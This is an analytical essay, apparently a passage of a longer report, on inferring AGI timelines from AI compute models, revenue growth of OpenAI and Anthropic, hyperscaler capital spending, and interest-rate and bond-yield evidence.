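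Three published models also connect investment to the automation of work. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, calculates "effective compute" by multiplying spending on the largest training run by the computing each dollar buys and by the efficiency of the software. Effective compute determines the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. In the model, companies and governments invest more as AI becomes visibly valuable, and AI then speeds up research on both chips and software. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate the length of the takeoff, the period between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them. He thought it about as likely as not to take less than three years. The takeoff is faster in his model if developers can still multiply their spending many times once AI reaches 20%.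 A spending boom before then leaves less room for further increases, so advanced AI arrives sooner but the takeoff tends to take longer.

Epoch AI's *GATE*, the whole-economy model in which automation pays for further investment, calculates the level of investment by finding the spending path that would leave people best off over time, given what automation will later produce. This makes it useful for estimating how much firms should invest if certain beliefs about AI are true. It is less useful for predicting how much they will invest, because real investors cannot foresee what automation will produce and may be unable to borrow enough to follow that path.

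The simplest of the three is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa published in February 2026. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its central equation gives the growth rate of software efficiency, S:

S′/S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Dividing by 1 − f accounts for people concentrating on the tasks that AI can't do. C is compute, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. The exponents α and ζ are the weights on labour and compute, and Kwa gives labour between 12% and 35% of the total. In the middle of his ranges, doubling compute speeds up software progress by about 60%, compared with about 16% for doubling the number of researchers.

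In a second equation, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C times S, increases. Kwa estimates that effective compute must grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73% of tasks. He starts with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency growing fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate, going from 50% to 73% would take between seven and twenty months. In the median simulation, AI can do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032.

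Kwa does not put much weight on the exact date. He spent about 15 hours on the model, set the parameters by educated guesswork, and doubts that anyone can test it against the past, because AI automated little research before 2025. His results depend most on β and on how quickly capability turns into automation. However, he does not vary the important assumption for a forecast from investment, which is that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, regardless of what AI earns or what investors think. He is therefore assuming several more years of very large spending.

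### Can money buy better algorithms?

Kwa's own starting figures give some reason to doubt forecasts based on investment. If software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute only 2.6-fold, better methods contribute more to growth in effective compute than chips do. Researchers have to discover those methods, and buying more servers does not guarantee that they will do so on schedule. Collecting good training data also takes judgement, though developers can pay experts to produce it.

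Some recent evidence supports the objection. Google has more AI compute than any other firm, and at the end of 2025 Meta owned more than OpenAI rented. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI described Google as apparently behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents, and Meta as trying to catch up. Anthropic became a leader even though its cloud bill in 2024 and 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. These comparisons are imperfect because Google and Meta use much of their compute for other things, but they are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that the biggest spender has the best model.

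The cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI, while chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective. Better software and smaller models must explain most of the fall. Chinese developers have also stayed fairly close to the leaders with much less money. The six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, but in October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on its cybersecurity index, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Following may be cheaper than leading, however, because followers can copy methods that others paid to discover.

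The usual reply is that researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They have many ideas, most of which fail, and they often can't tell which will work without training models. Epoch AI gives this as one of its reasons for tracking data centres. Consistent with this argument, it estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, and only a small part to the final training runs of released models.

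Experiments also suggest that the gains from better algorithms are difficult to separate from the gains from more compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute. If this account is right, some of the progress that forecasters have credited to algorithms depended on larger budgets, and a slowdown in spending would reduce measured algorithmic progress even if researchers kept having equally good ideas.

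How far researchers can make up for a shortage of compute is still unclear. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate this using the staffing and compute of four leading developers. Researchers could replace compute fairly easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest models. The data cover so few companies and years that choosing between the two versions is mostly a matter of judgement about how research works. The second seems closer to how developers behave, given how much they spend on experiments, but they can clearly settle some questions with small-scale tests.

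The objection is also losing force as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. Agents run on chips, so a company can now buy some research labour the way it buys training compute. The figure measures how much work the agents do, not how much they discover, and growth that fast cannot last long. But if agents become good at choosing experiments as well as writing code, money will buy algorithmic progress much more directly than it did when Davidson built his model.

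## Projecting revenue to an economy-wide threshold

Turning capital spending into a date takes a long chain of conversions, and revenue offers a shortcut. The forecaster chooses the yearly revenue that would show advanced AI had arrived, assumes a growth path from today's revenue, and works out when the path reaches the threshold. If revenue multiplies by the same factor every year, the calculation is short:

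years = log(threshold ÷ revenue today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Revenue is an attractive yardstick because AI companies can't earn much more than the world economy produces, which limits how high the threshold can be. Forecasters disagree widely about where to set it below that limit.

### How much revenue would count

In April 2025, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used wages to derive a revenue threshold for the full automation of remote work, which is close to AGI but leaves out physical labour. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

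The calculation assumes that AI companies would earn about as much as the workers did. Competition between developers could push prices far below wages, and AI could then do all remote work while AI companies earned much less than $20 trillion. If every dollar of AI revenue added ten dollars to output, AI companies would need only $600 billion of American revenue to add a fifth to US GDP, about $6 trillion. That would be $1.2 trillion worldwide if half their sales are American. The multiplier of ten is a guess, and a multiplier of three would raise the worldwide threshold to $4 trillion.

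Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project bases his forecast on the leading company's revenue alone. He expects it to be between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives. By AGI he means AI that contributes more to AI research than people do, measured by how much removing each would slow the research. He reasons that if one company earned $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output, the whole industry would probably earn at least half of today's world output, and AI that valuable would probably be AGI. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood near $10 billion at the end of 2025. If that growth continued, its revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028.

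The upper end of this range comes from an argument about what $10 trillion of sales would require. Larsen set the lower end at $100 billion because he thought AGI was unlikely before the end of 2026, which is a judgement about the technology. Revenue of $100 billion is not remarkable in itself, since Walmart takes in roughly $700 billion a year.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project made a projection using the highest threshold, $100 trillion, or most of the world economy. It assumed that the frontier companies' revenue would start at about $20 billion and grow 4.1-fold a year, reaching $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this result some weight but trusts its capability model more, because revenue trends change often and it prefers to forecast what drives them.

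### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye. Growth had been speeding up for two years, but newer figures suggest it has since slowed.

| Run-rate revenue, $ billions | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined | Yearly pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 | – |
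| Start of 2025 | 1 | – | 6.5 | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | 9 | 21 | 30 | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | 65 | 40 | 105 | 7.5-fold |
| End of October 2026 | 81 | 50 | 131 | 2.4- to 2.9-fold |

The last pace is a range because the August total combines an Anthropic figure for the end of July with a slightly later one for OpenAI.

Anthropic's latest revenue figure, from a regulatory filing, is an annual run rate of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). That is $10 billion more than at the end of September (TMTPost, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). The same filing warns that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, 2026).

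Run rates are informal, and each company calculates them differently. Anthropic reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes this formula from Reuters Breakingviews, which got it from an unnamed source. OpenAI combines its subscription income with a projection of a year's usage, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Either method can overstate annual sales if it extrapolates from an unusually busy month.

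Quarterly revenue is a safer measure than run rates, and Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Four times the latest quarter is $68 billion, which falls between the run rates for the end of July and the end of September, so in this case the informal run rates are consistent with the reported revenue.

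The quarterly figures also show revenue growth slowing, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, the third quarter was the first in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with about $6.8 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue 4.6-fold in a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, so usage grew faster than revenue.

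Shorter intervals are too noisy to use. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $71 billion in August and September, an annual pace of 1.7-fold, then grew at an annual pace of nearly fivefold in October. A forecaster who relied on each period in turn would have reached opposite conclusions within a few weeks.

OpenAI's growth has stalled for longer. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources (relayed in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Before that, revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters.

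### Gross and net sales

The combined total mixes two ways of booking sales made through cloud companies. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a hypothetical $20. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books such sales gross, so it would record $100 of revenue and list the $20 as a sales and marketing cost. OpenAI books them net, so it would record only $80 of revenue but the same profit.

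The difference between gross and net revenue caused confusion this autumn. In August, news outlets widely reported OpenAI's run rate as $68 billion. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had told investors it was approaching $50 billion. According to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, an unnamed source explained that the first figure included partners' gross sales, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, while the second was net. On the day of the *Financial Times* report, the Nasdaq index fell 1.25% and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%. Plotting both figures as one series would show revenue falling by about a quarter over a period when OpenAI said its run rate had grown 77%.

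For a distant threshold, the choice of method matters little as long as the forecaster uses it consistently. Starting from $68 billion instead of $50 billion, a 36% increase, brings the projected date forward by about three months if revenue triples each year.

The choice of which companies to count matters slightly more. Erdil's $20 trillion threshold applies to the whole industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic are only part of it. Exponential View, a research firm cited by You and Bye, estimates that all generative AI earns close to $200 billion a year. Starting from that total instead of $105 billion moves the projected date about seven months earlier.

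### From $105 billion to $20 trillion

Twenty trillion dollars is about 190 times $105 billion, or 7.6 doublings. If revenue triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months and reaches $20 trillion after 4.8 years, in mid-2031. Threefold annual growth is close to the industry's recent pace and well below its average since the start of 2024.

Now suppose the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling. The first doubling still takes 7.6 months. The second takes about 11 months, the third about 15, and an eighth would take nearly eight years. Revenue reaches $20 trillion after about 21 years, in 2047.

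If revenue instead grows linearly, adding about $120 billion a year as it did in the first part of 2026, it will take about 165 years to reach the threshold.

All three paths start from the same revenue and end at the same threshold. Erdil found the same spread when he projected the revenue of the chip-maker Nvidia, which he preferred because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to almost everyone building AI. Exponential growth would reach the threshold in seven to eight years, while linear growth would take centuries. As a compromise between the two, he thought it most plausible that the growth rate would fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. He did not claim to have measured the 30%, but argued that any reasonable slowdown would mean a wait of decades.

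That last claim depends on the threshold and on how large a slowdown counts as reasonable. The table gives the number of years from August 2026 until revenue reaches the threshold, starting with threefold growth.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | To $1.2 trillion | To $20 trillion | To $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 7 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 11 | 20 |
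| 30% | 3.8 | 21 | 49 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 46 | 149 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 126 | 612 |

(These figures lower the growth rate in steps, once per doubling. Lowering it smoothly makes the wait longer, at 25 years instead of 21 in the case of 30% and $20 trillion.)

If growth doesn't slow, the choice of threshold hardly matters, because raising it from $1.2 trillion to $100 trillion adds only four years. With a slowdown of 30%, the same change adds 45 years. For the $20 trillion threshold, the wait roughly doubles with each ten-point increase in the slowdown beyond 10%. The starting growth rate matters much less. Starting with fourfold instead of threefold growth cuts the 21-year wait to about 16 years.

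Past growth gives little help in choosing a row. Between the start of 2024 and August 2026, the two companies' revenue doubled more than five times and the growth rate rose. Growth seems to have slowed sharply since then, but those months follow an exceptional burst and cover only about a third of one doubling. According to data from the investment firm ICONIQ, ordinary software companies that are growing fast lose between a third and a half of their growth rate with each doubling once they earn more than $50 million a year. Slowing at that rate would put $20 trillion in revenue between 26 years and more than a century away. Forecasters can avoid choosing a rate of slowdown by fitting revenue to a capability index, but then they have to predict the index.

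### Does the projection assume its own conclusion?

Critics object that these projections are circular. AI companies could earn $20 trillion a year only if AI could do most remote work, so projecting that revenue assumes the capability. Critics also note that a restaurant chain growing 15% a year would eventually pass $20 trillion if its trend were extended far enough, but people don't take this as evidence that the chain will dominate the economy.

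The objection is hard to answer when stated in terms of probability. A sceptic might give AGI a 5% chance by 2031 and think AI can't earn $20 trillion without it. They must then give AI at most a 5% chance of earning $20 trillion by 2031. A trend line that reaches $20 trillion in 2031 gives them no reason to change their mind, because they already expect revenue to fall below that line.

Defenders of the method reply that AI differs from restaurants because it could in principle do everything people are paid to do, so its revenue has no obvious ceiling below the size of the whole economy. That may well be right, but it is an argument about the technology and would have been just as strong when AI companies earned nothing. The revenue trend adds an estimate of how quickly AI revenue could grow to that size.

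Revenue that companies have actually earned can count as evidence. Suppose the sceptic thinks revenue is three times as likely to triple in the coming year if AGI will arrive by 2031 as if it won't. If revenue then triples, the sceptic's 5% probability should rise to about 14%. A second tripling, with the same likelihood ratio, would raise it to about 32%. Someone who expects coding tools to triple revenue whether or not AGI is near would use a ratio close to one and barely change their estimate.

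So the projection is weak as a separate argument for AGI, but each year of growth can still be evidence for one view over another. The circularity also matters less as revenue gets closer to the threshold, because less of the growth has to be assumed. At $105 billion, revenue still has to double more than seven times, so nearly all of the growth is assumed.

### Whether growth has to level off

Every earlier technology sector slowed down. Erdil gives the example of internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then became about ten times slower, and after inflation the sector has doubled at most twice since 2000. Extending the trend from 1999 would have predicted an internet sector larger than the world economy within a decade.

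Rapid growth can also end abruptly. Moderna more than doubled its revenue in one quarter of 2021 by selling COVID-19 vaccines, and its sales later collapsed. No comparable emergency has inflated demand for AI, which makes its growth more impressive, but companies experimenting with a new tool could still cause a temporary surge in revenue.

The best reply is that sales of a fixed product level off once most people who want it have it, while a product that keeps improving can keep finding new buyers. You and Bye describe two such steps. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, passed a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023 after ChatGPT appeared, and then slowed to threefold growth. Revenue accelerated again when coding agents became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. On this account, the revenue curve is the sum of several S-shaped curves, and future growth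 depends on how many more steps remain. Agents that can handle large projects, or office work outside programming, could each start a new step.

The recent stall in OpenAI's revenue growth fits this account fairly well. Landymore reports that insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and said customers were not increasing their spending. If growth had come mainly from the gradual spread of existing products, one disappointing release should not have stopped it so quickly. But competition is a simpler explanation, because business customers can switch to another developer and Anthropic added $10 billion to its run rate in October. This is a good reason to project the industry's revenue instead of one company's. Larsen's method is especially vulnerable to this problem because part of Anthropic's tenfold growth came from catching up with a larger rival, which it can do only once.

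This reply turns the revenue forecast back into a forecast of technical progress, because it depends on whether better models will keep arriving and whether each will open a new market. Revenue can show that the last improvement was valuable, but it is weak evidence about the next one.

### More revenue from each chip

Developers need chips to serve customers, so revenue can grow faster than computing power only if each chip earns more. How serious this constraint is depends on the projected growth rate.

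The world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it keeps growing at that rate while revenue triples each year, revenue per unit of compute would have to double by the time revenue reaches $20 trillion, which seems achievable. The AI Futures Project's path is more demanding, because revenue would grow 4.1-fold a year for six years and revenue per unit of compute would have to rise about 16-fold. On Larsen's path, revenue would grow tenfold a year while Anthropic's compute roughly tripled each year, so revenue per unit of compute would have to rise about 11-fold within two years.

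The record so far gives little support to the steeper paths. In April 2025 Erdil estimated that AI earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and found that this had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, even though models had become far more capable. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and an annual revenue run rate of about $21 billion, or roughly $12,000 per H100-equivalent. The two figures cover different sets of chips, so the small difference between them means little, but revenue per chip has not risen anywhere near tenfold.

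Anthropic's revenue also fell relative to its spending on compute, from 2.08 times that spending in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 times in the third, according to the research firm Sacra. Nolan explains that this was partly because Anthropic had to rent capacity on short contracts that cost much more than its long-term ones. Each chip may therefore have earned as much revenue as before.

Developers have several ways to earn more per chip. They can move chips from research to serving customers, but OpenAI already spent about a quarter of its compute budget on customers in 2024, so this could at most quadruple revenue. They can also make models cheaper to run, or charge more for work that used to require an expensive professional. Greater efficiency raises revenue only if customers buy enough extra work to make up for lower prices. Some of the benefit goes to buyers, as when Anthropic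 lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts.

Erdil doubts that AI will escape this constraint soon. He expects the first systems that can do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people they replace. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This calculation supports his median forecast of about 20 years independently of the revenue trend. It relies on a rough estimate of a brain's computing power, and on the doubtful assumption that AI will use computing power no more efficiently than people do.

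### Trillions without AGI

AI might earn trillions without being able to do everything people do. The world spends enormous sums on engineering, medicine and law. Systems only slightly better than today's might take over much of that work during a decade of adoption while remaining poor at research, management or anything physical. A company's revenue could then exceed the top of Larsen's range even if AGI were still far off.

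The usual answer is to make speed part of the threshold. Businesses take years to build products around a new technology, reorganise their work and replace competitors that fail to adapt. If AI revenue reached $10 trillion by 2029, they would not have had time to do most of this, and the most likely explanation would be AI systems that can step directly into human jobs. The same revenue in 2045 would be much weaker evidence of such systems. In a smaller example, You and Bye think that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion in revenue by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if its capabilities never improve again.

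This answer is awkward for Erdil's middle path, in which revenue takes 21 years to reach $20 trillion. Slow adoption of limited systems could account for much of that revenue over such a long period, so crossing the threshold would no longer show that AI had automated all remote work. The method therefore works best for testing whether AGI will arrive within about five years.

### Value that nobody pays for

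Revenue can also understate what AI does. Many people use chatbots for free, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without paying its developer. When competition cuts prices, customers gain and measured revenue falls. If developers gave away most of AI's value, the world could change profoundly well before revenue reached $20 trillion, which is another argument for the lower thresholds.

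Developers' internal use of AI is harder to correct for. A developer with a system that could do AI research might keep it for itself, either because it was unsafe to sell or because faster research was worth more than sales. Chips running the system for internal research could not serve paying customers, so revenue might even fall as the most important capability arrived. By Larsen's definition, which concerns AI's contribution to research, AGI could then exist without being reflected in sales figures.

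Developers need income, which limits how long they could hold such a system back. Internal use also leaves some evidence. Epoch AI values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. A forecaster could add the result to sales because it is in the same units, though few developers publish the figures needed for this calculation.

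## Inferring what firms and investors expect

Revenue shows what customers have already bought. Firms that build data centres, and the investors who fund them, spend money now on something that will earn money years later, so how much they spend depends on what they expect. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring people's beliefs from what they do with their money. If a machine has to earn $40 a year to be worth its $100 price, a firm that buys it presumably expects it to earn at least that much each year. Forecasters have applied this reasoning to the AI industry's capital spending, to interest rates and to share prices.

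### What capital spending implies

Wachter and Wachter infer how productive the five hyperscalers must expect AI to be. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output, Y, depends on its productivity, z, and its capital, K:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

A firm that maximises its value keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. The Wachters assume that AI equipment loses 25% of its value each year and that investors require a 15% return, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. If productivity doubles, capital earns more, and the firm expands until its capital has doubled too. Because the best capital stock is proportional to productivity, economists can use the growth in firms' capital to infer how much firms think productivity has risen.

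The five firms spent $155 billion in 2022. If that only replaced worn-out equipment, and a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 their spending comes to $2,452 billion, including forecasts. The Wachters treat all of this as the response to a single jump in productivity, by a factor m, shortly before 2024. In the first year the firms replace a quarter of the old stock and enlarge it to m times its size. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Dividing total spending by the starting stock gives

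2,452 / 620 = 0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m

so m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75, or about 2.7. With a smaller jump, the investment would lose money.

The AI sector starts at about 3% of the economy, so multiplying its productivity by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted a far smaller effect in 2024. Based on a study of which tasks AI can do, he expected it to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

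Larger gains require more jumps. The Wachters assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | GDP added by AI by 2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The Wachters named the scenarios themselves. According to figures they cite, British income per person rose about 70% during the industrial revolution, so only their singularity scenario comes close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

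### Data and assumptions in the model

The spending figures for 2022 to 2025 come from company accounts. The forecast for 2026 and the Wachters' own estimate for 2027 make up three-quarters of the $2,452 billion. The 25% rate of wear is an assumption based on how long firms expect servers to last. With a 15% rate, the jump is 2.2 instead of 2.7.

The model also counts everything the firms spent in 2022 as AI investment. If only half of it was, and the other half has continued unchanged, the same formula gives a 4.4-fold jump. The gain in the moderate scenario stays at about 5%, because the larger jump applies to a smaller sector. But the gain in the singularity scenario rises from 58% to about 130%, because each further jump is also 4.4-fold. The estimate of the first jump's effect on GDP is therefore much more robust than the estimates for later jumps.

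The Wachters chose a 50% chance of further jumps because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether they happen. No spending data support that figure. They justify the timing with research-based forecasts from a survey of AI researchers and from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, where the median date for AGI was about 2028. The investment data alone support a gain of about 5%. A forecaster who treats the 58% as independent confirmation of research-based forecasts would count the same opinions twice.

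After 2030, the Wachters use a 4% yearly chance of a jump, derived from the stock market. S&P 500 shares pay dividends of about 1% a year. If investors require an 8% annual return, they must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year, and a 4% chance of a 2.7-fold jump produces that growth. The calculation leaves out the cash companies return by buying back their own shares, so 7% is probably too high.

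### Mistakes and races

The model shows what managers would have to believe to justify their spending, but managers can be wrong. The Wachters write that if the productivity gain never comes, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

Managers could also be right about AI and still build too much. Dasgupta and Stiglitz showed in 1980 that when the winner of a research race takes most of the rewards, each competitor invests as though it might win, and together they invest more than the prize justifies. Suppose five equal firms each expect to drive out the other four, and each builds enough capacity for the whole market. Total capital grows fivefold, and the Wachters' formula would give a fivefold increase in productivity even if AI had not improved.

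To address this, the Wachters repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The jump is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that the implied gain is high even for individual firms. But they still attribute all of a firm's growth to better technology rather than to customers it hopes to take from rivals. Oracle's figure is probably the highest because it is a small cloud company trying to catch up, not because it thinks AI is far more productive than Microsoft does.

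Other factors reduce spending. A firm with market power may limit capacity to keep prices high, and cautious managers may invest less than their beliefs would justify. Shortages of chips and grid connections can also prevent firms from building as much as they want. Nobody has measured how these effects compare with those of a race, but overinvestment seems the bigger risk because the five firms' markets overlap.

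The spending is still small compared with some executives' predictions. Amodei has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", most recently by about 2028. The Wachters interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is about 22 times the AI sector's 2027 output in their model, and reaching it would take roughly three further jumps. The hyperscalers' investment can therefore be profitable even if Amodei is badly wrong.

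### The interest-rate test

Capital spending reflects the beliefs of a few companies that have bet on AI. Interest rates depend on everyone who saves or borrows. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates should therefore show whether markets expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect AI to have killed them by then. In both cases lenders would demand a higher return. The standard equation for the real interest rate, r, which is the rate after inflation, is

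r = ρ + x + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here ρ is impatience, x is the yearly chance of human extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. The last term reflects uncertainty about growth, σ, which makes people save more and lowers the interest rate. If γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year raises the rate by eight percentage points. A 3% yearly chance of extinction raises it by three points.

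In the online post that began this work, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were radically underestimating it. Rates have stayed well below what the theory predicts for explosive growth. In May 2026 the US government's 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 2.7%. With γ at 1, impatience at 1% and no uncertainty, that corresponds to ordinary growth of 1.7% a year. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had still not shown up in interest rates.

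Low interest rates are good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but they do not show that investors dismiss it. Suppose AI will raise economic growth from 2% to 10% in 15 years. If investors were certain of this, the 30-year rate would rise by four points. If they gave it a 20% chance, the rate would rise by only half a point, because a bond's price averages its value across possible futures, and its payout is worth much more to people in the futures where they have not become rich. Government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy could easily hide a rise that small.

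Economists also dispute the link between growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brings new kinds of goods, extra money may remain as valuable to people as they get richer. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 2045, for example, has a good reason to save for it. A later version of Chow and colleagues' paper does find that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used short-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

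Interest rates could even fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who hold safe bonds expect their wages to lose value, so they save more and accept a lower return.

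### How risk holds rates down

The Wachters' model gives another reason safe rates might barely move. Expected growth pushes the rate up, but the growth comes in rare jumps. People buy safe bonds to protect themselves in years without a jump, and this demand pushes the rate back down. The table shows the safe rate at different levels of risk aversion, assuming a 4% chance of a jump each year.

| Risk aversion | No AI | AI sector at 39% of output | AI sector dominates the economy |
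|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

At a risk aversion of 3, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI dominates the economy, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. On this account, investors could expect very fast growth without safe rates rising much.

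However, the result depends on jumps being rare. The Wachters did not apply their formula for interest rates to the two years in which they assume a 50% chance of a jump. With risk aversion of 3 and AI at 8% of output, the formula raises the safe rate by about 2.5 points in each of those years, because expected growth rises much faster than the demand for protection when a jump becomes likely. Two years of higher rates would add less than 0.2 points to a 30-year yield, so a forecaster checking whether investors expect such jumps would do better to compare the yields of bonds that mature just before and just after them.

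### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies how yields change when news about AI arrives. It defines transformative AI more loosely than Karnofsky does, as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, including through the risk of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi collected 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured US government bond yields for up to 30 trading days before and after each one.

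Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and checked how often yields changed as much around those dates. For the 15 days either side of a release, the probability was about 4% after allowing for the number of bonds tested. For the 30-day window it was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

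Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around them. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, with p-values below 1% for the 15-day window and 4% for the 30-day window, but did not change clearly around the 13. If yields respond to the pace of AI progress, they should have risen around those 13 disappointing releases. They suggest that these releases were still mildly good news, because forecasts of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly around them too.

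The direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts for news that brings explosive growth or extinction closer. Under a simple version of that theory, each release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would add up to a fall of almost 1.5 points in expected annual growth, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that AI enriches wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy bonds with those savings.

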